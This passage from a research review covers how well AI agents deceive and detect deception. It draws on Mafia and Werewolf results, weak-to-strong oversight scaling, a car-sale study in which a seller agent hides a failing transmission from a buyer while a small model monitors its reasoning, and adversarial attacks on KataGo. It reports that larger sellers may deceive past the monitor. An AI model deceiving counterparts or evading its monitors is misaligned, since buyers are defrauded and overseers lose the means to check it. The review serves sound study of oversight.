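If the detective is more convincing than the mafioso by 1 point, raising v, the formula's "detection" parameter, from 1 to 2 cuts the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12%. If the mafioso is more convincing by 1 point, the same change raises it from 73% to 88%. This parameter actually measures how sensitive the listener is to who argues better, and a very good liar can fool a sensitive listener more easily. The formula fits least well where the mafioso is likely to win, so the second pair of figures is less certain.

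Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, voting correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model when it came out in 2025, was right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5 mini was the best detective in the small game but did badly in every Werewolf role, including the Seer, whose job is similar. A Seer who speaks up early may die the next night, whereas the small game has only one vote, so a detective loses nothing by speaking up at once, as GPT-5 mini did in 99.8% of games.

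Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, suggest a way to reconcile these results. They model skill at a game like Mafia as flat among weak models, rising with general capability over a middle range, and flat again among strong ones. If deception starts to rise before detection does, tests would show deception pulling ahead in mid-range models and might show detection catching up in later ones. That would fit the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results, but nobody has tested the same models in all of these games.

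Engels and colleagues also calculated how well weaker models could supervise a stronger one through a chain of intermediate models. A gap of 400 Elo points means the stronger player would win an ordinary contest about 91% of the time. At that gap, supervision succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% in a debate game.

### A car seller with a secret

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate the sale of a used car listed at $12,600. Only the seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and it had instructions to hide this. A third agent, the monitor, read the seller's private reasoning as well as its messages, and warned the buyer whenever it judged that the seller was being deceptive. The monitor ran on Qwen 2B, a small model with about 2 billion parameters.

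For each seller model, the researchers checked 20 of the monitor's warnings by hand. The last column of the table applies the share that were correct to all of that seller's warnings.

| Seller | Buyer | Warnings in 100 negotiations | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 2B | 179 | 65% | 116 |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 2B | 108 | 90% | 97 |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 27B | 103 | 90% | 93 |
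| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95% | 91 |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 235B | 83 | 90% | 75 |

The monitor flagged Qwen 2B, the smallest seller, most often, but much of the difference came from false alarms. Qwen 2B sometimes got confused about its role and wrote incoherent messages, which the monitor wrongly flagged as deception, while the larger sellers deceived more coherently. With only 20 warnings checked, the number of correct warnings for Qwen 2B could plausibly range from about 73 to 151. The data therefore don't establish that the smallest model deceived more than the others.

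Coffey and colleagues also can't establish that the larger models deceived less, because nobody counted the deceptions that the monitor missed. The monitor's 91 correct warnings about Kimi K2.6 could mean about 100 deceptive messages if it caught 90% of them, or about 300 if it caught 30%. They suspect that the larger models' long reasoning overwhelmed the small monitor or disguised their intentions better. They could test this by checking a random sample of the messages that the monitor passed, which would be easier than in most studies of lying because they already know what the seller was hiding.

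The monitor's warnings helped buyers. When Qwen 27B was buying from Qwen 235B, it walked away from 41% of negotiations with the monitor on, up from about 8% without it. But Qwen 2B bought the car from Qwen 235B more than half the time despite the warnings. A weak negotiator may learn that the other side is lying and still not know how to respond.

In one set of negotiations, Coffey and colleagues told the seller that a monitor might be reading its reasoning. Deals fell from 59 to 44, but the seller did not become noticeably more honest. Its warnings rose from 103 to 109, a difference small enough to be chance.

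### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Both players in Go can see the whole board, but a player can still win by finding positions that its opponent misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it.

The attackers steered KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, though they weren't good at Go themselves. In the best-known version, KataGo forms a ring of connected stones and keeps playing as if the ring were safe while the attacker surrounds it. Human experts have learned the method and can use it to beat superhuman programs without computer help.

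KataGo's developers and outside researchers have tried to remove the weakness, with limited success so far. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past every defence.

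Even a defence that survived would be hard to trust, because failing to find an attack puts no upper limit on how much a perfect opponent could win, though a successful attack does give a minimum. Researchers could calculate the upper limit for the poker program Cepheus, but Go is far too large for that calculation.

Being stronger overall therefore doesn't protect an agent from a weaker one that has studied it, whether the weaker one is hiding or seeking. The attackers needed a lot of practice against KataGo, which a rival state would rarely allow. But the same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so an attacker may be able to practise on a similar system instead.

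### How much the rules decide

The balance in these games depends heavily on their designers' choices. Ahn and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, in every role and changed only how the crewmates' software handled memory and planning. The impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%. That drop is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models they compared as impostors, which had win rates of 70.8% and 36.5%. With a different model in every role, the same software change raised the impostors' win rate from 44% to 52%.

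Smaller details of a game's rules also affect the results. In Costa and Vicente's game, detectives did 7 percentage points better when they spoke last. In *Among Us*, designers could make the impostors win more often by giving the crewmates more tasks, or less often by extending the time limit, without changing how well anyone lies or detects lies.

The rules also require some players to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that their game measures how well a model can deceive, not how willing it would be to deceive if it had a choice. An impostor gains nothing by proving that it is the impostor, so these games leave out the verifiable disclosure that can settle a dispute between states.
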